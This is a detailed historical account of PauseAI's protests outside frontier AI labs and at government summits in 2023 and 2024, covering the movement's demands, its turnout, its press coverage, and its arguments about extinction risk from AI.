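# PauseAI protests outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offices, 2023 to 2024

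## The call for a pause and the group that took it to the street

PauseAI is an international, mostly volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt to the training of the most powerful AI models. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its supporters began protesting outside technology companies' offices the same month. The companies they chose in 2023 and 2024 included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Many such companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do.

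An office protest, or picket, here means a demonstration on the public pavement outside a company's building, without a strike or blockade. The demand for a pause that PauseAI made at these protests was two months older than the group.

### The open letter of March 2023

The call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose co-founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023). The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, though the press reported it a week later. It asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Under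 the proposal, models already on the market could stay there and most AI research could continue.

The letter gave no measure of "more powerful". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers regard as a fair proxy for a model's power, but gave no figure. Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them, while governments worked on regulators, liability law and the tracking of large computing facilities. The institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would interrupt the race long enough for the companies to start coordinating. As a precedent, it cited biologists' halt to experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in 1975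 settled rules for them.

Early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By the end of March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and the total later reached 31,810. The letter leaked before its release date, and pranksters or opponents added people who had never signed, so the early lists are not fully reliable. The institute said it had since tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

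No general pause followed.

### Why some researchers feared extinction

Meindertsma set out the fear behind the campaign in a summer 2023 article with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival. They argued that an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people could also do AI research, so it could help build a better AI, which could build a better one still. They called this process an intelligence explosion and said it would end in a superintelligence, a system that outsmarts people as people outsmart insects. Such a system might pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly or that training had distorted. People might then die out as a side effect, much as other species have died out while humans grew food and expanded their economies. Nobody had solved the problem of making an AI's goals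 match human values, known as alignment, and Barten and Meindertsma doubted that anyone would get it right the first time, with no second chance.

The step from "cleverer" to "unbeatable" drew the sharpest criticism. Barten and Meindertsma compare humanity to someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using evidence and argument to do good, replied that the stronger mind can lose from a bad enough starting position. The commenter could beat the chess program Stockfish if it began without its queen, and would lose to an angry bear in a cage despite having a PhD. Confidence that Carlsen will win rests on his record against other players, and there is no such record for a conflict between people and AI. Someone replied in the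 same thread that an AI with most of the world's information, and far greater speed, would hardly start at a disadvantage. The critic thought a human defeat unlikely but did not call it absurd, so the two sides disagreed about how probable the disaster was and who had to prove it.

On 30 May 2023, the heads of all three labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signers from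 the field at more than 350, though Meta's leaders were not among them.

The sentence proposes no policy. A signatory could agree with it and still train larger models, and the three labs continued to do so. It still helped protesters. At PauseAI's first pickets, a few days earlier, they had accused companies of running a risk that many people considered science fiction. From June onwards, they could point out that the companies' chief executives had signed a statement about that risk.

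### A pause with no end date

According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its early demand was close to the letter's. Organisers of a London protest that May called for a global moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and quoted the letter in their announcement.

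The differences are in how long the pause lasts and who enforces it. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a halt until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If alignment proves unsolvable, it wants the halt to be permanent. PauseAI also argues that a technical solution would not be enough by itself, because a superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country to control.

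PauseAI also supplies the threshold that the letter lacked. A model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any of these tests:

- it has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations;
- its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's.

An inspector could check the first two from records and hardware. The third depends on a forecast, so it is harder to enforce, but it is also harder to evade with a smaller, more efficient model. Barten and Meindertsma recognized the same difficulty in 2023, when they wrote that regulators should adjust any limit on computation as training methods improved.

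An international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would run the system. Developers would need its approval for new training runs above a certain size. The proposal gives the example of one billion parameters, a thousandth of the size that triggers the halt. Developers would also need approval to release finished models, after independent testers had checked them for dangerous capabilities. To catch violations, PauseAI suggests tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. The rules would not cover narrow systems, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images.

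This would require a treaty, which PauseAI wants every member state of the United Nations to sign. The Future of Life Institute had been able to dismiss the worry that rivals would catch up, because six months was too short for them to do so. This argument does not apply to an open-ended pause. PauseAI accepts that, and says nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on. Yet the same proposal urges individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, home to nearly all the leading companies. The two positions are consistent if a national pause is a temporary first step. Barten and Meindertsma proposed this sequence in their article, with the United States and Britain pausing at short notice and an international agreement following before competition between nations undermined the pause.

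### PauseAI US

The American organisation began with one person, Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who was researching wild animal welfare at the research group Rethink Priorities when the open letter appeared. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she says the letter showed her a way to help "that wasn't being tried". In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she recalls that individual gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 allowed her to leave her job and work as an independent organiser, and that she also received a grant. She told The Inside View, in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that her first protest was at Meta's building in San Francisco, against the company's practice of letting anyone download its language models.

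She then turned this work into an organisation. PauseAI US registered in California as a non-profit corporation on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*. A British company, PauseAI UK, had registered four weeks earlier. The Dutch foundation behind the international network, usually known as PauseAI Global, dates from 13 February 2024, according to a later edition of PauseAI's *Legal Information*. PauseAI US is therefore legally slightly older than the foundation, which outsiders might take for its parent.

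In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, PauseAI US explained that it stayed separate from PauseAI Global mainly because it lobbied American politicians and had to follow American law closely in doing so. Elmore said PauseAI Global should ideally be an incubator that helped national organisations start and then left most of the campaigning to them. She also disagreed with Meindertsma, who wanted to pay volunteers stipends, whereas she preferred to hire staff to direct them. By then she had three full-time employees, while PauseAI Global had none and Meindertsma was running it alongside a business. Elmore was asking donors to choose her organisation over his, and admitted she was biased.

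In 2023 and 2024 the two organisations were allies despite these differences. PauseAI US protested in support of the common proposal. Both organisations kept their protests lawful and broke with the founders of Stop AI, who did not. The alliance ended in 2026, when PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. PauseAI's reason, as quoted in comments under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, was that it accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character. Several commenters thought that distinction untenable, while others said that Elmore's manner had driven away possible supporters.

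### Why protest outside a company

Although only governments can sign a treaty, Tegmark had offered a reason to protest at companies when he explained the open letter in the spring of 2023. He described the heads of the labs as idealists whom competition prevented from doing what they thought was right. None of them could resist their shareholders alone, he said, but enough public pressure "on the whole sector" would let them "all pause in a coordinated fashion". The organisers of the London protest that May included this passage in their announcement.

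The argument is that a lab that stops by itself loses ground to its competitors and faces objections from its investors, while someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. An executive who would gladly stop if everyone did therefore has good reason to continue. Pressure on all the companies together changes this, because each executive can expect the others to face the same demand and can tell shareholders that the public left no choice. Tegmark did not think there was time for a gentler remedy. According to a *Summary* of a podcast he recorded just before the letter came out, he saw safety research falling behind AI development and thought a coordinated global pause was the only chance to change course.

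The Future of Life Institute believed that the executives really wanted to stop and that competition was holding them back. Their signatures on the extinction statement are consistent with that view, but equally consistent with a belief that AI is dangerous and that their own company would develop it most safely. PauseAI has since become less trusting. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes distinguished leaders who feel trapped in the race from those willing to gamble with everyone's lives to win it. They see no use in encouraging the second group and think only binding rules would help.

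Pickets also have a practical limitation, because each one targets a single office, while the pressure Tegmark described has to apply to the whole industry. If only the picketed company agreed to pause, the result would be the lone pause that he thought no executive could sustain.

PauseAI US relied more on a different argument, that protests outside a company could influence the public. It aimed to move the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as open to discussion. Elmore's organisation thought people were making a reasonable but mistaken inference from the lack of protests: if AI companies were doing something so dangerous, "how come there aren't people in the streets?" A protest at a lab would answer that question and give news crews something to film. Voters would then take the danger more seriously, and elected officials would follow them. On this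 view, even if the company ignored the protest and no treaty was ever agreed, the protest could do some good by making milder safety laws easier to pass.

Some support for the last link comes from Brussels. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Her answer is what their theory would predict, but she is only one politician, and the account comes from campaigners who were raising money. The same theory is awkward for a small group, because Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly the idea that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A protest by a handful of people can show commitment, but it also makes the group's small size visible.

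Neither argument requires the company to grant anything, and both suit a general pause demand, which calls on governments or the whole industry to stop training more powerful models. A company-specific demand instead calls on one named company to change something it has done or promised. Managers could meet it without waiting for rivals or a treaty, but they could also meet it in full and keep training.

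## Starting with almost nobody: Google DeepMind and OpenAI, May 2023

PauseAI was a few weeks old when its supporters first protested outside a frontier lab. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) put its membership at about 140 people on Discord, the messaging application where Meindertsma had started the group. Meindertsma said most of them worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. Organisers could count on very few members in any one city, but the group announced pickets in London, San Francisco and Brussels for the same five days in May.

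The organisers had particular reasons for choosing each company, but they made much the same general demand for a pause at each one. A single company could not have granted most of what they wanted.

### The plan for King's Cross

Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student at University College London (UCL), organised the picket at Google DeepMind's building in the King's Cross district of London. PauseAI (2023) published a plan for protesters to stand outside the office from noon to two on Friday 19 May and from five to eight on the evening of Monday 22 May. Over the weekend, they would recruit outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference in London. The schedule suited a small group because DeepMind's staff would be going out to lunch during the Friday picket and going home during the Monday one. Few of them would be at work at the weekend, so the organisers could look for recruits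 among conference attendees, who had probably already heard the case for worrying about AI.

The organisers wanted a moratorium on AGI development, more public awareness of the danger, and "social pressure on Google DeepMind and other AI companies". They also hoped to build a movement and set a precedent for regular, perhaps weekly, protests. They aimed for up to 30 people at the first one.

They worded the central demand in two ways. The plan called for a moratorium on developing AGI, while the online invitation to the same event called for one on systems more powerful than GPT-4. A lab could train a larger model and still claim to respect the first moratorium by denying that the model was AGI. The second wording at least allows a comparison with an existing model.

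PauseAI promised a "wholly lawful, legal and non-arrestable protest" and said protesters would stand on the pavement, a public space, not on private land. On private land, the owner could have told them to leave, and the picket would have turned into a dispute about trespass. Employees and passers-by would also meet them on the pavement.

The organisers wanted the tone to be "informative, inclusive and even humorous rather than confrontational and disruptive". They mainly planned to have respectful conversations and hand things out. Speeches were more likely than singing or chanting, and people might come in costume.

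Stewart arranged a two-person banner with the PauseAI logo and hoped to have stickers and badges, but did not order placards in bulk, partly because there was little time and partly because nobody knew which messages worked best. Protesters were to make their own with cardboard and a marker pen, and anyone willing to print more could ask for funding. Stewart planned to hand out copies of the Future of Life Institute's open letter instead of flyers, and possibly a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

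The plan also listed many possible slogans. Some described the problem ("Solve alignment first", "What if we can't pull the plug?") and others a remedy ("Don't build AGI", "Global AI treaty, now"). The organisers marked one proposal, a global referendum on AI, as more controversial than the rest. None mentioned DeepMind, so protesters could have used them outside other labs too.

### Two campaigners and a plate of brownies

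In *Watch out! The robots are coming*, Foot (2023) reported for the Camden New Journal, a local weekly, that the two campaigners outside DeepMind were Stewart and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old AI research engineer. They had a banner and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies, and they stressed that they were not targeting only DeepMind.

The turnout of two was far short of 30, but it should not have been a complete surprise. Two people had replied to the online invitation to say they were going, and two others had said they might.

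Foot mentions no speeches, chants or costumes. With only two people, a stall with free food was probably the better choice anyway, because it looks much like any other street campaign and chanting would have looked odd. It also let them explain the argument at length to passers-by who stopped. Stewart told Foot that AI was "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change", and also talked about lost jobs, social media addiction and political polarisation. Miller warned of an intelligence explosion that would leave AI cleverer than Einstein. He added that AI became more fun and useful as it became more dangerous, until it turned harmful. Miller compared the warnings to early ones about climate change, when experts were worried and the public was only starting to hear of it.

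DeepMind did not reply. Foot could not get a comment and quoted the company's website instead, where it promised to be a responsible pioneer.

The headcount is from one visit, which Foot does not date. BT's plan to cut 55,000 jobs, announced on 18 May, was all over the news that day, so the visit was most likely on Friday the 19th. There is some evidence that the Monday session also went ahead. Kahn (2023) mentioned in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, published in Fortune on Wednesday 24 May, that Pause AI protesters had begun picketing DeepMind "earlier this week", but gave no number. Nobody seems to have reported on the recruiting at the conference, so it is unclear whether the weekend brought anyone new to the Monday picket.

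The protest got little attention beyond the neighbourhood. Two years later, Foot wrote in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the Islington Tribune, the New Journal's sister paper, had been the only media outlet to report it. Fortune and Politico mentioned the picket only in passing, so the claim is fair if it means a report from the scene.

The weekly protest at DeepMind did not happen either. PauseAI's list of its protests includes no others outside the company's office in 2023. The group returned there in 2025, expecting more than 100 people.

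### Three days at OpenAI

The San Francisco picket was due to start at one o'clock on Saturday 20 May, outside OpenAI's headquarters on 18th Street, and to last three days. Nearly everything known about it comes from PauseAI's announcement, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023). If the three days ran consecutively, the first two fell on a weekend. The organisers could expect to meet fewer employees then than Stewart did at DeepMind on a Friday lunchtime, but a weekend would have suited volunteers with jobs.

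The organisers said they chose OpenAI because it was building the most powerful models, with GPT-4, and because it had opened them to plugins, add-ons that connect a model to other companies' software. They believed that this had sped up AI development "drastically". They asked the company to "take responsibility and support a pause on giant AI experiments", but not to withdraw the plugins. They also urged an international AI safety summit for policymakers and the public.

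OpenAI could not call a summit of governments, though it could have endorsed the idea. It could have supported a pause, but the organisers did not say what would count as support. A public statement by Altman might have been enough, or the company might have had to stop training. The vagueness made it easy to agree to join the protest, but it also meant that nobody could later show that OpenAI had refused.

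The announcement was almost warm towards OpenAI's employees. The organisers said they had "a lot of respect" for the company's work and the people who did it, and they asked participants to be peaceful and respectful. This tone suited their request, since they were asking the company for help as well as accusing it.

No count of the people who came appears to have been published. Volpicelli wrote a few days later that the group had organised a protest in front of OpenAI's offices, and Foot mentioned one in San Francisco at about the same time as London's. So it is reasonable to believe that a protest took place, but the announcement is the only source for the claim that it lasted three days.

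### Five people outside Microsoft

Microsoft's Brussels protest, on Tuesday 23 May, is the best documented of the three. Microsoft was not a frontier lab in the sense used here, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and PauseAI (2023) blamed it for racing Google and Anthropic to build stronger systems. The date also suited a protest because Microsoft was holding an AI event at its lobbying office that day, Google's chief executive was in Brussels to meet legislators, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act, a law that could restrict risky AI applications.

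Volpicelli counted five protesters. One of them, Ruben Dieleman, worked for Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, and another was a robotics student who would not give his name. Microsoft said in a statement that it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone building or using it had an obligation to do so responsibly. The statement did not address a pause. Meindertsma had also arranged to see a European Commission cabinet official that day, but the meeting was postponed.

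In its press release for Brussels, PauseAI explained why a protest outside a company's office should end in a demand to governments. It argued that competition keeps companies and countries from stopping first, so governments need a summit to agree on a pause together. PauseAI used Microsoft as an example of a company that cannot be relied on to stop, but on the same page it also called Microsoft well placed to "take responsibility and support a pause", as it had said of OpenAI. Both statements can be true if a company might welcome a rule that it would never adopt alone, as Tegmark hoped.

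One placard in Brussels read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". The figure appears to come from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. PauseAI summarized the result in its press release by saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI will mean the end of humanity. It asked whether readers would board a plane if half of the aircraft engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

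The survey supports a weaker claim. Kahn (2023) reported in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* that about half of the researchers gave more than a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which could but need not mean human extinction. A quarter put the chance at zero. The comparison with aircraft also gives the forecasters too much credit, because engineers can estimate the odds of a crash from earlier crashes, while the forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from.

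The London slogans used a higher figure, a 30% chance of bad outcomes, which came from people working on AI safety. PauseAI (2023) cited a survey with that average again in June and added that individual estimates ranged from 2% to 98%. Many people go into AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, so their average is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. This doesn't make the risk negligible, and Kahn, though he did not know who was right, thought any chance above zero justified working on it. But a sceptical Microsoft employee who looked up the placard's number would have found a good reason to distrust the protesters.

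### Which protest came first

PauseAI has given two accounts of how its protests began. Its *About Us* page puts Brussels first, as does *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) in Fortune. But PauseAI's list of protests starts with DeepMind on 19 May, followed by OpenAI on the 20th and Microsoft on the 23rd.

The reporting from that week matches the list. Volpicelli, writing the day after the Brussels protest, described the London and San Francisco protests as past events, and the BT news dates Foot's visit to King's Cross to about the 19th. The DeepMind protest was therefore the first, four days before the one at Microsoft. The version that puts Brussels first may have taken hold because Meindertsma, the founder, was more involved there. He spoke to Politico about that protest and had planned to lobby the Commission on the same trip, while Stewart ran the protest in London.

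The San Francisco organisers had said theirs would be "the first protest in history to address AI safety", but it was PauseAI's second protest, held a day after the first.

### Altman's talks and the move to Parliament Square

On 24 May, the day after Brussels, Altman spoke at UCL during a world tour. The queue for the 985-seat hall ran up the stairs and down the street, past what Kahn described as half a dozen young men with signs telling OpenAI to give up on AGI. One of them used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex and risking humanity for his ego. The protest was less good-humoured than the one planned for DeepMind, although the protesters also stopped to talk with curious people.

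Stewart had helped to organise this protest too, but told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with Pause AI. That is hard to reconcile with his part in the DeepMind picket days before, and Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, later called him one of the founders of Pause AI in Britain. PauseAI lists the UCL protest as "not officially PauseAI", but the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group that tested slogans and paid for billboards, credited PauseAI with it. The most likely explanation is that the same few people were acting under more than one name and had not yet settled who was responsible for what.

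The UCL protesters came closer to a company-specific demand than any of that month's official pickets. They wanted OpenAI to stop pursuing AGI until scientists knew how to make it safe. This was a lot to ask of a company founded to build AGI, but OpenAI could have done it without a treaty. Stewart also repeated the general demand for a pause until researchers had solved alignment.

Protesting at a talk had practical advantages over protesting at an office. Hundreds of people interested in AI had to walk past, and reporters were already there to cover Altman. According to the Campaign for AI Safety, the protest made headlines on BBC News. Protesters could also approach Altman. Business Insider, citing The Guardian, reported that after a speech to an Oxford University business society that May, Altman went over to student protesters with signs reading "stop the AGI suicide race" and debated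 with one of them. The report may describe the same evening at UCL. None of the reports on the office pickets mention an executive coming out to talk.

PauseAI used the method again on 16 June, when Altman spoke at the Melbourne Convention and Exhibition Centre. Michael Huang organised the protest, and Samoylov (2023) wrote in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* that "several activists" took part.

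Most of the summer's other protests were aimed at governments. PauseAI held a candlelit vigil at the United Nations headquarters in New York on 3 June, and on 8 June its supporters went to Parliament Square in London to demand a summit, which the British government had announced the day before. The announcement met PauseAI's first demand less than three weeks after the DeepMind picket, though there is no sign that the pickets influenced it. When the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to look into extinction risk from AI, even PauseAI's ally Samoylov credited others, congratulating the academic David Krueger and the Center for AI Safety in *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*.

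PauseAI changed its demand once a summit was planned for the autumn. At the government's Office for AI on 29 June, it urged Sunak to stop the development of more dangerous systems in Britain without waiting for the summit. Sunak had just set up a £100 million taskforce on AI safety, but had also said that the taskforce should "dramatically speed up" British AI capability. Like Barten and Meindertsma, the protesters saw a national pause as a first step towards a global one.

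Two weeks later, outside the Foreign Office on 13 July, PauseAI (2023) called directly for a global pause on the largest training runs. It asked the UN Security Council, which Britain was chairing that month, to impose the pause. The group did not expect the labs to stop voluntarily, noting that nearly four months after the open letter, "not one AI company has yet obliged".

In June, Khatsenkova's *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (2023) introduced PauseAI to Euronews readers as a collective trying to influence the European Union. Supporters returned to the Foreign Office on 18 July, the day the Security Council discussed AI, but PauseAI cancelled a protest planned for the same day at the United Nations in New York. The last protest of the summer took place in The Hague on 11 August and lasted an hour. According to the Campaign for AI Safety, activists there called on the Dutch government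 to make AI risk a priority.

| Date in 2023 | Place | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and 22 May | Google DeepMind, London | Two on one of the days, according to Foot |
| From 20 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | No separate count |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | Five, according to Volpicelli |
| 24 May | Altman's talk at UCL, London (not officially PauseAI) | About six, according to Kahn |
| 3 June | United Nations, New York | No separate count |
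| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | No separate count |
| 16 June | Altman's talk, Melbourne | "Several", according to Samoylov |
| 29 June | Office for AI, London | No separate count |
| 13 and 18 July | Foreign Office, London | No separate count |
| 11 August | The Hague | No separate count |

WIRED put attendance at fewer than ten people each time, which is the best estimate for the dates without a separate count and is consistent with the counts that exist. Turnout in London may have grown slightly after the two-man stall, but the counts are too few and too small to show a trend. Stewart's hope for a regular protest partly came true, as PauseAI demonstrated in London on four more days between early June and mid-July, though always in Westminster rather than at DeepMind.

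## Protesting in several countries on one day: October 2023 and May 2024

After a summer of protests that each drew a handful of people, PauseAI tried coordinated protest days, when groups in different countries demonstrated with the same demands. The first was Saturday 21 October 2023, shortly before governments met to discuss AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The second was Monday 13 May 2024, shortly before they met again in Seoul.

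Protesting on the same day made small groups easier to notice. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), an article in TIME, covered twenty people outside a London ministry because they were part of a protest in thirteen countries. A group that size would normally interest a local paper at most.

Protesting in several countries on one day also took little central work. PauseAI supplied one explanation, one list of requests and one press release, while local organisers found a site, chose a start time and collected sign-ups. On its page for the October protest, PauseAI (2023) invited anyone whose country was not listed to discuss it on Discord.

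Protesting in several countries on the same day may also have helped with recruitment. Elmore told The Inside View that many people in technology find protesting embarrassing and think a small crowd makes a cause look weak. She disagreed, because everything she had organised had started small and grown. But anyone who did feel that way would probably have found it easier to stand with a few others in Copenhagen if people were doing the same in London and Melbourne.

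### Why the dates fell just before summits

PauseAI's proposal depended on a treaty, so governments had to meet. The group's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* concluded that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit". The group's precedents were the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on toxic pollutants.

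Both treaties show that governments can agree to restrict a profitable product. They are weaker precedents for a pause because manufacturers could sell substitutes for many of the banned chemicals. A company that stopped training larger models would have no obvious substitute to sell, and its government would give up a technology it hoped would bring growth and military strength.

A summit also reduced the number of people protesters had to persuade. Before the Seoul summit, PauseAI wrote that it wanted to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" who would attend, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). This is a good reason to protest in several countries beforehand. In October, the organisers asked each group to call on its own country's delegates, who were still at home and could change their position.

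By then, though, the hosts had largely decided what a summit was for. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the Bletchley Park meeting, had called a pause "premature" and did not expect "hard controls" to come out of it. PauseAI included both remarks in its October press release, so it knew the host had already declined to offer what it was asking for.

### Seven places or eight

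In their last announcement, the day before the October protest, the organisers listed seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. They expected it to be the largest AI safety protest so far.

Other lists differ. An early one from Campaign for AI Safety (2023) included Jerusalem, Brussels, Italy and Germany, but not Melbourne, Ottawa, Copenhagen or Boston. PauseAI promised protests in eight countries in its press release, listing Jerusalem and Berlin but not Boston, although the same web page also had the list of seven places. Elmore later told The Inside View that there had been seven protests, so seven is the best figure. The changes suggest that organisers added a city when somebody offered to run a protest there and removed it if the plan fell through.

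PauseAI said it was working with "collaborators", but the only one it named as an organiser was Align the World, which ran the Ottawa protest. The Campaign for AI Safety advertised the protests in its newsletter. Elmore organised the San Francisco protest herself, three months before PauseAI US became a legal entity.

### Three sets of requests

The protesters addressed policymakers, companies and summit guests. They asked policymakers to stop companies from building a superintelligence, using rules and hardware restrictions that applied before training began. They argued that a dangerous capability is hard to contain once it exists. They asked summit guests to put safety ahead of economic growth and to "be the adult in the room".

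The request to companies was milder. PauseAI accepted that many people in the industry were frightened of AI but "locked in a race", and asked them to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle". It also asked executives who had signed a statement about extinction to say publicly that they would rather not build the technology if they had the choice.

A company could have done this without stopping any work or waiting for a rival. The request also suited the trapped executive Tegmark had described, who would lose little by agreeing to it. It was closer to a company-specific demand than a call for a treaty, though PauseAI addressed it to the whole industry. But in 2023 the group did not explain what a company would have to say to satisfy it. *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, PauseAI UK's invitation to a march in London in February 2026, specified that a chief executive would have to promise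 to back a pause if every other developer paused at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were complying.

The organisers used one text everywhere, so it could not suit every audience. One sympathiser hesitated to share the October announcement with left-wing activists, expecting them to find a limit at GPT-4's level far too weak and ask why the protesters did not want GPT-4 deleted. Another asked why the protest opposed larger training runs but not the manufacture of better chips. Elmore replied that this protest was about governments' plans for regulation, and that limits on computing power were the most immediate way to control the strongest models. She expected to campaign on hardware later.

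PauseAI also overstated its case for urgency. It called human extinction "likely" because average estimates of its probability ranged from 14% to 40%, but even a 40% chance means extinction is less likely than not. A 14% chance would still be an excellent reason for governments to act, so the exaggeration added little to the protesters' case and made it easier to criticize.

### A park in San Francisco

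The San Francisco group stood in a park, many of them in orange shirts. One participant estimated that 30 to 40 people came over the two hours. Nobody seems to have published a count for the other six places, and the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) recap mentions speeches and solidarity but no numbers. PauseAI had predicted the largest protest for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". It was probably the largest, since the San Francisco turnout alone exceeded every known count from the summer and the 25 people Elmore had brought to Meta's building on 29 September.

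The same participant guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past. Perhaps a quarter of the groups on foot took a leaflet, and some drivers honked in support. But about 80% of the protesters were people the participant already knew from the Bay Area's AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist circles.

Elmore estimated that her first two protests cost around $2,000 each, not counting her salary, and she thought that was cheap. The participant objected that the protesters bore most of the cost, because many of them could have spent the time on work worth $100 an hour or more. At that rate, two hours of 35 people's time is worth $7,000, excluding travel, so the estimate of more than $10,000 in total is plausible. Others replied that few people would have worked on a Saturday afternoon anyway, and one said the experience had been worth paying for. The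 objection applies more to researchers who gave up a working day than to people who would have spent the afternoon with friends.

Elmore expected most of the audience to see the protest later, in photographs and video. She was disappointed that journalists showed much less interest than they had in the Meta protest, and she told The Inside View that the link between a San Francisco park and a summit in another country might have been "too tenuous".

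The London protesters met at two o'clock in Parliament Square Gardens, opposite the Houses of Parliament. Stewart told Foot beforehand that he had become slightly more optimistic about politicians because the British government seemed to be taking AI more seriously than other governments were. He thought the protesters' job was to say that this was still not enough.

### At the fence of Bletchley Park

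Eleven days later, on 1 November, PauseAI protested at the summit itself, at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. The two-day event brought together governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers, according to the *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023).

The protesters could not get near the summit. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described high metal fences, road blocks, heavy rain and dozens of police officers on foot, bicycles and horses. She could not get close enough to see the grass. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". Kabir Kumar, a protester, told her that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to be an adult, but he did not think the world was on course for that and doubted that the summit would change it. Rowley did not report how many people protested.

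PauseAI repeated the three sets of requests but went further than in October, calling for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. PauseAI (2023) began by praising Britain for its £100 million of safety funding, the summit and a planned AI Safety Institute. It then argued that the government wrongly believed it had many years to prepare, because it was relying on forecasts made before ChatGPT. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date of the first AGI had moved from 2047 to 2026 in eighteen months. A forecast that changes so much is a poor basis for assuming any particular date, including a distant one.

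Other groups campaigned during the same fortnight. The Campaign for AI Safety paid for a few billboards in London calling for a pause, and Control AI, another pressure group, ran a bigger campaign with a YouGov poll in which 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The Campaign for AI Safety also promoted a British petition for a worldwide moratorium, which had 48 signatures. Finding and signing a petition takes more effort than answering a poll, though less than protesting in a field outside Bletchley in the rain.

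The 28 countries at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks of AI, including the difficulty of controlling it and keeping it in line with human intentions. PauseAI called the declaration an important first step but far from enough, because it did not require anyone to pause. The summit led to further meetings in South Korea and France, which gave the group new dates to organise around.

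### Thirteen countries and fourteen cities

PauseAI reused much of the October text for the May 2024 protest. An early draft of the protest's page (PauseAI, 2024) copied the three sets of requests almost word for word, replacing Bletchley with Seoul. The draft also listed 13 May, a Monday, as a Saturday, the weekday of the 21 October protest. The lowest average estimate of extinction risk had fallen from 14% to 9%, but PauseAI still called extinction likely.

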